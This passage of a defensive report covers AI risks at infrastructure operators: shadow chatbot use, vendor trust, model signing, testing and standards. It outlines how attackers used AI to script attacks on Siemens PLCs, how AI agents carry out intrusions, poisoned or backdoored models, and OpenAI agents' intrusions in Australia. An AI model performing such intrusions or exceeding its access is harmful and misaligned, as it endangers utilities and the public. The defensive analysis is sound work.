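Participants at 26 of the 27 operators described shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, as common. The other operator had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people used unapproved tools. Staff mostly used ChatGPT and similar chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations or help with code. Participants reported no unapproved AI agents and no shadow AI in safety-critical work.

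Old systems were part of the reason staff used outside tools. One participant mentioned databases from the 1980s, and staff looked elsewhere when the approved tools could not handle their data. Some regulated operators also plan their spending four or five years ahead, which makes it hard to buy an approved tool quickly. Most operators did not try to ban chatbots outright, because staff could use them on their own phones, where the employer would see nothing. Many provided an approved alternative, usually Microsoft Copilot, and monitored what staff uploaded to other tools.

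The participants reported no serious incident. However, staff had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft submissions to regulators into public chatbots. At one operator, software that monitors for data leaks had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Some participants thought the risk was small because no customer data had leaked. Whether customer data has leaked is a poor test for infrastructure, because an attacker can use a wiring diagram that contains none.

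Blocking public chatbots would solve only part of the problem. Vendors also switch on AI features in software the operator has already approved, and administrators can install AI tools without asking anyone. At one operator, staff had built their own AI systems for searching internal documents, and managers found out only when the staff wanted to share them.

The study's main weakness is its choice of participants. Twenty-five of the 32 were executives, senior managers or leaders of digital, data and AI work, and only one had a security and risk role. Senior people know their organisation's policy but may not know what a technician does at a remote station. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, so the result of 26 out of 27 can't be treated as a national rate. Actual use could be higher than the participants believed, since staff have reasons to hide unapproved tools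 from managers.

### Should operators trust large AI vendors?

Participants in the study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues disagreed about how much risk vendors posed. Some thought existing purchasing checks could manage it. One of them spoke of "big trusted vendors", and another argued that such companies were unlikely to mishandle data because they depend on their reputations. Others felt they could not judge the risk because they did not know how vendors used their data or what internal controls the vendors had. One complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want". Foreign ownership was another concern. The researchers do not report how many participants took each view.

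The two sides were partly worried about different things. A company with a valuable reputation has a strong reason not to misuse a customer's drawings, but much less reason to warn a small water utility before every model update. Good intentions also do not prevent accidents, as OpenAI's slow discovery of its agents' intrusions in Australia showed. So a utility needs to know what its vendor changed and when, even if it trusts the vendor's motives.

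### Attackers who use AI

In the attacks on infrastructure that authorities described in 2026, AI appears mainly as the attacker's tool. An operator that uses no AI can still face such an attack.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) is a joint warning that five US agencies issued in August. The attackers' targets include manufacturers, energy companies and water utilities, and one of the controllers they look for is the CPU 314, the Siemens model with only 128 kilobytes of working memory. The agencies describe a method with several parts:

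1. The attackers use Censys or ZoomEye, services that catalogue devices on the internet, to find PLCs that outsiders can reach.
2. With AI assistance, they write a script around snap7, a free library for communicating with Siemens PLCs.
3. The script connects to the PLC. If the owner never set up a password, the attacker needs no software flaw to get in, although the attackers can also exploit known flaws.
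4. The script reads and writes data blocks, the parts of a PLC's memory that hold values such as tank levels and set points.
5. It imitates an ordinary monitoring tool, so security staff may overlook it.

Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the hackers' activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and testing tools so they can cause disruption later. The joint warning adds that some owners may not realise their PLCs are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote access.

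An attacker can also use AI after breaking into an operator's office network. According to the industrial security company Dragos, this happened in January 2026 at the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Alspach reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network, identified an industrial gateway and a SCADA management platform, and then researched how to gain access.

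Other tools, called agentic offensive frameworks, automate more of the work by having AI agents carry out several stages of an attack, such as finding a weakness, breaking in and copying data. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice about one of them, the open-source program ARTEX. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy, health care and telecommunications.

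CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), names ARTEX and four similar tools. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Without such numbers, nobody outside CISA can calculate how often operators suffer these attacks.

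### Suppliers, exposed devices and weak passwords

Some attackers combine AI with access through a supplier. Ampyx Cyber summarises an October Microsoft report on Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, and a supply chain compromise of ConnectWise, whose software IT contractors use to manage customers' computers remotely. The group used ARTEX to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. If it spread those attempts evenly, each organisation saw about 1.3 a minute, which could pass for employees mistyping their passwords. In several cases the group gained privileged access to cloud systems within three hours. The summary does not give the number of infrastructure operators among the targets.

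Suppliers can also fail their customers without any AI being involved. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware to attack Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

Attackers have also reached physical equipment in much simpler ways. In November 2023 a group linked to Iran took over an internet-facing PLC at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, apparently because it still had its default password, and staff switched to manual operation. In April 2025 attackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about four hours, apparently after getting past a weak password. In 2026 CISA issued another warning about PLCs, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*.

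| Case | Part played by AI | Main route | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens PLCs, United States, 2026 | Helped to write attack scripts | Exposed devices, weak or missing passwords, known flaws | Reconnaissance and testing |
| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Helped to investigate the network | Compromised office network | Attacker located OT systems |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Automated parts of the attacks | Supplier compromise and mass sign-in attempts | Privileged access to cloud systems |
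| Synnovis, London, 2024 | None reported | Hospitals' supplier | Postponed appointments |
| Aliquippa water authority, 2023 | None reported | Exposed PLC with a default password | Switch to manual operation |
| Bremanger dam, 2025 | None reported | Weak password | Valve open for about four hours |

Ampyx Cyber cites a Censys count of 134,000 industrial control system hosts exposed to the internet. A script that tried one every second would get through them all in about 37 hours. Not every attempt would succeed, since a reachable device may still have a strong password, and the count does not show how many of the devices control something important. But an attacker who only wants an easy target can fail on thousands of devices and still have many left to try.

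### How well can AI attack industrial equipment?

Assessments from the autumn of 2026 agree that AI makes attacks faster and more numerous, but differ on how much new ability it gives attackers. In September, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the situation as "not disastrous just yet". CISA's November alert says that attackers using the agentic frameworks it describes still rely on the same techniques and target the same weaknesses.

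Ampyx Cyber reports that Google's security researchers similarly judged attackers' use of these frameworks in October to be early, unsophisticated and noisy, but successful. In one case, an agent tested 27 permissions in a cloud account in 23 seconds, much faster than a person would. Britain's NCSC found no new capability for typical attackers, but it saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, some of which caused downtime. It expects the tools to become stealthier.

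The five-agency Siemens warning sounds more worried. It says AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attacks on industrial controllers. This can be true even if the NCSC is right about typical attackers. They already know how to steal passwords and break into office networks, but far fewer of them know how to program a PLC, so AI can help them more with that.

An expert at a security company told Alspach that attackers once had little reason to study a system with perhaps only 12 examples in the world, but that an AI model can now do much of that work for a few dollars. He also expects defenders to use AI to build protections for such systems, which were previously too rare to interest security vendors. His company sells security services, so it has an interest in both claims.

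Getting into a PLC is also easier than using it to cause a specific physical effect. In many older Siemens controllers, a data block holds values without the names engineers gave them. An attacker who reads the number 320 may not know whether it is a tank level in centimetres, a motor speed or a timer. Changing the number at random could do damage, but making a particular tank overflow requires knowledge of the plant. Engineering drawings would supply some of that knowledge, so those that employees upload to chatbots deserve more protection than some managers give them.

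Laboratory results suggest that automated attacks on ordinary networks are already practical. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete multi-step simulated network intrusions without human help. This ability matters to infrastructure because many attacks on operational technology (OT) begin in the office network, even if the same models would struggle with the OT itself, such as the control systems of a pumping station.

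### Has a compromised AI component caused physical disruption?

None of the cases above is a publicly confirmed example. At Aliquippa and Bremanger, attackers reached equipment without going through AI. In the Siemens campaign, the attackers used AI to help write their scripts, but it was not part of the victims' systems. The March attack on LiteLLM did compromise an AI component that many organisations used, but its known result was stolen credentials. An operator could have kept a case private or mistaken one for an ordinary fault.

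The danger to operators may be overstated. Poisoning a model takes preparation, and the attacker then has to wait for a vendor to use the poisoned data and for an operator to act on a wrong answer. An attacker who can find a PLC with a default password has little reason to go to that trouble. The AI that operators are known to use mostly drafts text or gives advice, so staff can often stop a mistake before it affects equipment.

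It may also be too early for the record to show much. Plants without AI components cannot be disrupted through them, and New York's regulator asked for its first list only in September. Problems are also hard to detect, because a poisoned model's wrong answers look like ordinary errors and an unapproved chatbot leaves the operator few records.

The absence of recorded physical disruptions through AI may be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If n operators use AI for advice or control for one year, and each has a probability p of suffering a physical disruption through it, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n, assuming that the operators' risks are independent and investigators recognise every case. The table shows the highest value of p for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent.

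| Operators using AI for a year | Investigators recognise every case | Investigators recognise one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.15% |

A lack of reported incidents would be strong evidence of low risk among 10,000 operators with good detection, but among 100 operators with poor detection, a risk of 15 per cent a year could go unnoticed. The New York filings could help to show where that state's utilities fall between these cases, provided that analysts count advisory and control uses separately. Shared suppliers weaken the evidence further. If ten utilities depend on one vendor, a year without reported incidents at all ten may reveal little more about that vendor's security than a year without them at one.

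The second explanation is more convincing for direct control, where little use has been documented. The first better describes what attackers are doing now. A water utility with an internet-facing PLC and a default password has a better-documented problem than one whose pump predictor only advises a planner. That could change if the second utility let the predictor start and stop the pumps.

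## How can an operator vet an AI component and connect it safely to old equipment?

An operator has the most influence over an AI vendor before signing the contract. After that, it relies mainly on protections it controls itself, such as limiting which data leave the plant, restricting what the AI system can reach and making sure plant staff can work without the system.

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and their partner agencies cover both stages in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. It has four principles:

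1. Understand AI. Operators should learn how AI fails, agree with suppliers who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task. This includes the business case, the data the system needs, the vendor's role and the problems of fitting AI to older equipment.
3. Set up governance and assurance. Senior managers, engineers and security staff should share responsibility, test the system thoroughly and bring it under the operator's existing security rules.
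4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Staff should monitor the system, be able to intervene, and have a plan for when it fails.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no prices. The only infrastructure operator it lists among its contributors is the oil company BP, which has far more staff and bargaining power than a small water utility.

### The business case for a generator predictor

The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. The organisation sets its requirements before choosing a product.

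| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Warning before a failure | 30 days |
| Downtime | 25 per cent less |
| Maintenance costs | 15 per cent lower |
| Overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of running time, speed and quality of output | 10 per cent better |
| Data collection | Within 80 per cent of network bandwidth |
| False alarms | Rare, and with enough context for staff to act on them |
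| Data security | Protection in storage and in transit, with a log of every access and change |

The case requires "reliable" detection but sets no limit on missed failures. A utility that depends on the generator during power cuts should add one.

CISA and its partners advise operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. For a generator, this could be an alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit. Such an alarm might not give 30 days' warning, but it doesn't depend on a vendor's cloud, and an engineer can read the rule that triggers it.

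The answer may depend on an operator's size, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a small utility spends $60,000 a year maintaining one generator and loses 80 hours a year to unplanned stops. Meeting the targets would save it $9,000 and 20 hours a year. If the subscription, gateway and staff time for testing and monitoring cost $40,000 a year, the utility would break even only if each avoided hour of downtime were worth $1,550. A larger operator with ten such generators would save $90,000 and 200 hours a year. Because much of the security work is the same for ten generators as for one, its costs might be only $120,000 a year, and it would break even at $150 an hour.

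A trial may not show whether the product works. If the generator normally stops four times a year, a 25 per cent reduction would mean three stops. Even with a predictor that had no effect, chance would produce three or fewer stops in about 43 per cent of years. A utility with one generator would need many years of results, or records from other customers.

The bandwidth limit matters most on old networks. Eight vibration sensors that each take 10,000 two-byte readings a second produce 1.28 megabits a second, more than a 1-megabit radio link can carry. If a small computer beside the generator sends one four-byte summary per sensor each second, the load falls to 256 bits a second. An outsider could also learn less about the plant from the summaries, though the model may predict less accurately without the full readings. Even the 80 per cent threshold could be too high here, because it would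 let the predictor use 800 kilobits a second of the 1-megabit link. A utility whose SCADA traffic needs 300 kilobits a second would have to set a lower limit.

### What should the contract require?

CISA and its partners tell operators to demand details of any AI inside a product, including AI built into ordinary industrial devices. The joint guidance on AI supply chains led by ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) adds audit rights and continuity of service to these demands. The table lists the main terms and their limits.

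| Contract term | Risk it reduces | What it costs the utility | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor discloses every AI feature and where each model runs | Hidden internet connections and unknown suppliers | Staff time to question the answers | The vendor may not know all its own suppliers |
| The vendor uses plant data only for agreed purposes and stores them in agreed places | Leaks, and training on sensitive records | Perhaps a higher price or a less accurate model | The utility can rarely see inside the vendor's systems |
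| The vendor gives notice if it finds that the AI may give bad advice | Acting on wrong results | Someone must read the notices and act on them | Faults the vendor has not noticed |
| The utility can switch AI features off | Faulty updates, and attacks through the AI | Keeping another method ready | Some devices may lose other functions too |
| The product works on site or without a constant connection | Routes in from outside, and loss of the vendor's service | Local hardware and upkeep | The utility has to install updates itself |
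| The utility has audit rights and a promise of continued service | Poor security at the vendor, and sudden withdrawal | An auditor's fee | A bankrupt vendor cannot keep its promise |

The duty to give notice of bad advice goes further than the usual duty to report security flaws. If a predictor underestimates wear in one type of bearing, the customer needs to know, even though the software may have no flaw that belongs in a public catalogue.

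The agencies also warn that a model can retain readings the operator would normally keep only briefly. If a vendor trains a model on a generator's voltages and temperatures, traces of those readings may stay in the weights after the vendor deletes the original files. A ban on training with the data therefore protects the operator better than a right to have the data deleted.

A small utility is unlikely to get a large vendor to change its standard contract, but it can compare several vendors' terms or join neighbouring utilities in sending them a list of questions. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four US departments and agencies, suggests some easier checks. Buyers can consult approved product lists and certifications, ask how the vendor handles security flaws, and check whether it is authorised to issue CVE numbers for flaws in its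 own products. These checks give some indication of how seriously a vendor takes security, but little information about a particular model.

A utility usually has less bargaining power after the purchase. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports a SANS Institute survey that asked 696 industrial security practitioners how long it would take to replace their main automation vendor. In response, 42 per cent said one to three years, 28 per cent said three to five, and 6 per cent said they could not do it without rebuilding the facility. A separate predictor should be much easier to replace than a whole control system. But if the AI is built into the controller, the utility can stop using a bad AI feature only by switching it off or replacing the controller, so the right to switch it off is the contract term most worth insisting on.

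### What the bills of materials list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software inside a product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes it as a "nested inventory" because a program contains libraries that contain other libraries. In July 2026, international agencies updated the minimum contents of an SBOM with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced a US list from 2021.

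An ordinary SBOM could list every library in the generator predictor and still leave out the training data. In May 2026, cyber agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published supplementary minimum elements for AI systems (G7, 2026). According to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) should cover models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and other dependencies. The next table shows what the two lists might contain for the predictor.

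| List | Invented example entries | Question the utility could answer |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | LiteLLM, version 1.107.0; a database library; the smaller libraries inside each | Does the product contain the LiteLLM release that attackers altered in October? |
| AI-BOM | A base model and its developer; the vendor's fine-tuned version; a dataset of bearing failures; the cloud provider | Whose model did the vendor start from, and who supplied the data? |

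WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing centre, points out that an AI-BOM can also show a utility which outside services a product depends on and which datasets or models may contain sensitive information.

After an attack on a software library, staff can quickly search an SBOM to see whether they use it, but the SBOM is only the supplier's statement of what the product contains. If the vendor leaves out a component or never learned where a dataset came from, the list will look complete even though it isn't. For a hosted service, a list from January may describe software the vendor replaced in March, so the contract should require a new list with each release.

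Someone also has to read the SBOMs, and a predictor with 200 libraries can produce a steady stream of flaw reports, most of them irrelevant to how the utility uses the product. A utility without security staff might reasonably ask its system integrator to watch for urgent ones. CISA's zero trust guide says that makers of old OT products rarely supply SBOMs, so the utility may get a good one for the new predictor and none for the controller that sends it data.

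AI-BOMs are also new, and vendors may not have them. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the G7 document as voluntary. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cyber security agency ANSSI expects the contents to change as AI develops. A small utility that receives no AI-BOM can still email the vendor to ask for three of the facts it would contain: who built the base model, what data the vendor added, and where the model runs.

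### How does a signature on a model work?

A cryptographic signature lets a buyer check that a file came from a particular developer and that nobody has changed it since. The developer has a private key, a secret number used to make signatures, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, has developed a signature format for AI models. Signing and checking take five steps:

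1. The developer's software calculates a fingerprint of every file in the model, including the weights and settings. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
2. The software puts the file names and fingerprints into one list, called a manifest.
3. It uses the private key to calculate a signature over the whole manifest. The developer publishes the signed manifest beside the model.
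4. The buyer's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
5. It recalculates the fingerprint of each file it has downloaded and compares the results with the manifest.

*model-signing 1.1.1*, a free tool, carries out the last two steps in this order. Suppose an attacker changed the weight *a* in the toy pump predictor from 0.8 to 0.4 after the developer signed it. The file's fingerprint would no longer match the manifest, so step 5 would fail. If the attacker also put the new fingerprint into the manifest, step 4 would fail, because creating a valid signature requires the private key.

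The buyer must also know whose public key it is using, since an attacker can sign a fake model with their own key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a service that issues certificates tying a key to the signer's identity. The buyer can then reject any signature that does not come from the expected developer. NVIDIA, which makes many of the processors that run AI, signs each version of the models in its catalogue.

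A valid signature, like a matching fingerprint, proves nothing about how the model behaves. Signing protects users only if the developer's training systems are trustworthy (Google, 2025). An attacker who takes over the developer's release process may also be able to obtain a valid signature.

The tools for checking a model file are free, and checking even a large model usually takes minutes. But a utility that subscribes to a hosted predictor never receives the file, so it can only ask the vendor to verify the base model's signature, sign the fine-tuned version, and record which version produced each prediction.

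### Testing before connection

A model file with a valid signature could still contain harmful code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using file formats that cannot run code and scanning for malicious content. It also advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated computers until tests are complete, and the same precaution makes sense for model files. Isolation limits the damage a malicious file can do and makes any attempt to contact an outside server easier to notice. This precaution requires little more than a spare computer and someone who knows how to use it.

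Scanners miss some malicious files, and the Centre concedes that buyers may find it hard to verify how well these tools work. Fine-tuning a model or removing some of its weights can break up hidden malware, but often makes the model less accurate. A utility that lacks the skills to retest the model should leave these changes to its vendor.

CISA and its partners describe testing in stages. The utility starts with a simple simulation, moves on to realistic equipment outside the working plant, and uses the real generator only when those tests have gone well. A virtual controller, which imitates a PLC in software, can speed up tests that do not involve physical effects. A utility that cannot afford a test rig can ask which controllers and operating systems the vendor has tested. The vendor may not have tested the AI component with a controller from the 1990s, in which case the first real test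 of the two together will take place at the plant.

An acceptance test checks whether the product meets the thresholds in the business case. The utility can replay old sensor records and see whether the model would have predicted known failures 30 days ahead. The vendor must not have trained the model on those records, or it may have learned the answers. Suppose the utility has records of ten failures and accepts any model that predicts at least nine. A model with a true detection rate of 60 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. However, the test would also reject about one in four models with a true detection rate of 90 per cent.

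With only two recorded failures, the test is much weaker, since a model that catches 60 per cent of failures would catch both 36 per cent of the time. A small utility could combine its records with those of other owners of the same type of generator. It can also test the model on faults that require no failure history, such as a disconnected sensor, a temperature in the wrong unit or a link that stops sending new data. These tests are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger the utility does not know.

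The results apply only to the version the utility tested. Version pinning means staying on that version until staff approve another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a register of approved model versions and fresh tests for each new one. For a hosted predictor, the vendor has to agree to keep the old version available, perhaps running both for a month so the utility can compare their rankings. Pinning prevents unannounced changes but also delays security fixes, and a vendor may charge extra for it or refuse. If the vendor refuses, the utility can submit the same 50 old records every week and investigate if the answers change. This takes a few minutes a week, but a change in behaviour could affect the generator for up to seven days before the next check.

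### Sending data out without letting the AI in

When the predictor is ready to connect, CISA and its partners prefer a push-based design, in which the OT network sends selected data out and the AI system has no lasting access inward. For the generator, the data could take this route:

1. The controller sends its readings to the historian, as it did before the utility bought any AI.
2. A program beside the historian calculates summaries and pushes them to a server in a buffer network, known as a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the OT and office networks.
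3. That server keeps a record of what it receives and sends the summaries to the vendor's cloud.
4. The maintenance planner reads the vendor's predictions on an office computer. Nothing returns to the OT network.

Firewalls along the route allow only connections that start on the OT side. An attacker who took over the vendor's cloud could read the summaries and falsify the predictions, but would have no open connection to the controller.

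Replies still travel back through a firewall, because ordinary internet connections need the receiver to confirm that data have arrived. A flaw in the sending program might let an attacker exploit those replies. A data diode prevents this by physically blocking any return signal, typically with a light source on the sending side and only a light sensor on the receiving side. The sender cannot confirm that a message arrived, so many systems send data more than once. The vendor also cannot repair anything through the diode, so a technician has to bring updates to the site.

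CISA's zero trust guide covers these and other ways to protect equipment that lacks built-in defenses. Under zero trust, being on the internal network is not enough to give a computer access, and designers assume that an intruder may already be inside. CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply the office version unchanged to OT. An old PLC cannot check a user's identity, so newer devices around it have to do so.

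| Measure | Risk it reduces | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-only transfer through a buffer network | The vendor's systems become a lasting route into the plant | Firewalls and a server that staff must maintain | Wrong firewall settings, and attacks through replies |
| Data diode | Network attacks that return along the same link | Special hardware and site visits for repairs | Infected USB sticks and laptops, and any other link |
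| Segmentation, which divides the OT network into separate zones | An intruder at one station reaches all the others | Mapping the network, new equipment and perhaps an outage | Attacks within one zone |
| Jump host, a single guarded computer through which all remote support must pass | Stolen passwords and unsupervised vendor access | A server with frequent updates and monitoring | Harmful commands from an authorised engineer |
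| Secure tunnel between sites for old protocols | Someone reads or forges messages on the way | A gateway device at each end | The last stretch between the gateway and the PLC |

A jump host is particularly useful with legacy controllers because it can require a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, before anyone reaches a PLC that has no password of its own. The utility can open access for a two-hour repair and record everything the vendor's engineer does. Staff need a separate emergency route in case the login system fails.

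Some security measures can disrupt old plants. CISA warns that scanning a network by sending test messages to every device may knock a legacy device offline, so staff should usually map the network by listening to existing traffic. CISA also prefers signatures to encryption in many control networks, because a controller can still read a signed message if the certificate behind the signature expires, while an encryption failure may stop communication.

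Security consultant John Strand, quoted in The IT Nerd, objects that this kind of advice often ignores how infrastructure works. He argues that operators cannot isolate some legacy systems from the rest of their network without serious operational problems. This is a strong objection to requiring every plant to segment its whole network quickly. It applies less to a new predictor, because the plant already runs without one and the utility can choose not to connect it. If the old network is too interconnected to segment, the utility can use a separate vibration sensor instead.

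Basic separation would also help against attacks that don't involve AI. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states were attacked. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office computers. A small utility should take such devices off the internet and change their passwords before buying a data diode.

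### How much control should the AI have?

The generator predictor only gives advice. CISA and its partners recommend limiting how far AI can control OT without human approval. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false answers.

Suppose the utility later wants the predictor to reduce the generator's load when it detects strain. Engineers could program the controller to accept only settings between 70 and 100 per cent of full load and to limit changes to 5 percentage points every ten minutes. An attacker who took over the model would need about an hour to bring the load down to 70 per cent and could go no lower. Plant staff would have time to notice and switch the AI off.

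These limits work only if they are set in the controller and the AI system has no permission to change them. They take engineering time and, on an old controller, probably an outage to install. An attacker could still cause wear by moving the load up and down within the permitted range, so engineers might also limit the number of changes per day. A small utility may find it simpler to use the AI only for advice, since the utility would then not need a new control program.

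CISA and its partners recommend recording the system's inputs and outputs during operation under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell whether an employee or the AI made a change. The agencies also suggest statistical process control, which raises an alarm when results move outside their normal range. If the predictor averages four alerts a month with a standard deviation of two, a common rule of three standard deviations would flag any month with more than ten. This rule would miss a predictor that had stopped working, because zero alerts is within the normal range. The utility therefore needs a separate check that fresh data are arriving and that the model still responds to a known test record.

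The operator should also decide in advance when to stop using the predictions. For example, it might return to inspections on a fixed schedule if the data are more than 24 hours old or the model misses two failures in a row.

### Working without the AI, or without SCADA

The easiest fallback from an AI system is the method it replaced or supplements. For the generator, that is the old inspection timetable and the fixed vibration alarm. Keeping both in working order reduces the saving from AI, because staff have to keep doing some of the old inspections to remember how.

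An attack through the AI's connection could force a more drastic step, such as disconnecting SCADA and running the plant by hand. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15 per cent of SANS survey respondents were fully capable of this for more than 48 hours, 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know.

Security executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. If their office IT failed completely, 38 per cent expected to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, 62 per cent expected to manage for a time on manual controls, and none expected to halt. Hinton cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. Both groups could be right about some plants, because a plant can lose its office IT and still have a working SCADA system. But executives who plan on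 manual controls should be worried that 40 per cent of practitioners do not know whether those controls would be enough.

The 48-hour test is demanding because of the staff it requires. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. A utility with 12 field staff could fill only two posts continuously. If everyone worked 12-hour shifts seven days a week, the same 12 people could fill six, but they would soon be exhausted. Watts Bar, the Tennessee utility with 32 automated tank and pump stations, could not reasonably put a person at each one. Teams would have to drive between stations, and engineers would need to know in advance how long each tank can go without attention.

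Recovery also depends on records and tools. CISA advises operators to back up controller programs before and after every change, test the backups, and keep licensed engineering software on site. For an old controller, that software may run only on an equally old laptop, which the utility must also maintain. Printed wiring diagrams and instructions are cheap and remain readable when the network is down.

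Regular testing appears to help. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include OT in their wider recovery planning, 46 per cent expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. Hinton notes that these figures are estimates, not measured recoveries. Better-funded organisations may also be more likely both to run tests and to recover quickly.

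Exercises often leave out the people who would operate the valves. Zorz reports that only 58 per cent of exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to attend, while 83 per cent require the office IT security team. In the practitioner survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay the response or put operations at severe risk. A small utility could begin by running one pump station by hand for a single shift, with its most experienced engineer present but told to help only if something goes wrong.

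## Which baseline security standards exist, and what do they require?

A water utility that tests its pump predictor, keeps the vendor's cloud out of its OT network and practises running stations by hand does more than most governments require. Minimum standards fall into three groups. General security baselines cover all of an operator's systems, whether or not they contain AI. AI security standards cover how organisations build, buy and maintain models. Product rules bind the companies that sell devices and software.

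Some of these documents are laws and some are voluntary. Several of the most relevant ones are still drafts.

### CISA's performance goals

The main general baseline in the United States is CISA's voluntary *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), which set out minimum IT and OT security practices for operators in every critical infrastructure sector. CISA chose practices that small organisations could afford, and left out zero trust because many small operators do not yet have the basics in place. Version 2.0 came out on 10 December 2025, and CISA plans to revise the goals every two to three years.

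Two of the goals apply directly to an AI vendor. Under goal 1.D, the operator's contracts should require vendors to report security incidents and vulnerabilities within a period the operator sets. The operator should also record serial numbers, checksums or digital signatures to check that a vendor's OT hardware and software are genuine. The new goal 1.E covers managed service providers, which run a customer's systems remotely. The operator should understand what the provider does and address any security gaps the contract leaves.

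None of the four goals that CISA lists as new in version 2.0 is specific to AI. The pump predictor's vendor could meet both supplier goals and still replace the model without telling anyone, because a retrained model is neither an incident nor a vulnerability. The previous version had a separate goal on security requirements for suppliers. CISA merged it into goal 1.D and says its purpose survives, but 1.D now covers only notification and authenticity, so it doesn't help a utility choose the more careful vendor.

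The goals are more specific about old equipment. If patching an OT device is impossible or would endanger safety or availability, the operator should apply and record compensating controls that make the device unreachable from the public internet or its flaws harder to exploit. The operator should also prioritize upgrading or replacing devices that cannot support strong passwords.

CISA rates the cost of each goal as a share of the operator's yearly security budget. Low means under 5 per cent, moderate means 5 to 15 per cent, and high means above 15 per cent. The two supplier goals are each moderate, while fixing known flaws and hiring outside testers are each high. Together these four would take more than 40 per cent of the budget, even at the bottom of each range. CISA rates changing default passwords as cheap, simple and highly effective. The ratings apply mainly to IT, so a utility with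 1990s controllers may find the work harder than rated.

Separate federal rules apply to parts of the US electricity, pipeline and water sectors.

### IEC 62443 for industrial systems

Engineers who design control systems often follow IEC 62443, a series of standards from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory. Different parts apply to operators, the integrators who install and maintain systems, and product makers.

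Under this method, engineers first divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. They then give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against a deliberate attacker with simple tools and general skills. Level 3 protects against an attacker who knows industrial systems, and level 4 against one who also has extensive resources.

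Suppose the water utility sets level 2 as the target for its pump stations. A controller that uses ordinary Modbus cannot meet this target by itself. A firewall that blocks unauthorised commands to the controller might bring the zone as a whole to level 2, even though the controller is unchanged.

In the 2024 edition of part 2-1 of the series, which covers operators' security programmes, the IEC acknowledges that control systems can last more than 20 years and that most legacy systems will meet only some of the requirements. Operators can use compensating measures for the rest.

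The IEC 62443 series has no specific requirements for AI training data, model weights or retraining. Part 4-1 requires product makers to manage the security risks of third-party components, and a downloaded model could count as one. But a vendor could still send out a poisoned model in a properly signed update without breaking the rules for updates.

### NIS2 and Australia's infrastructure law

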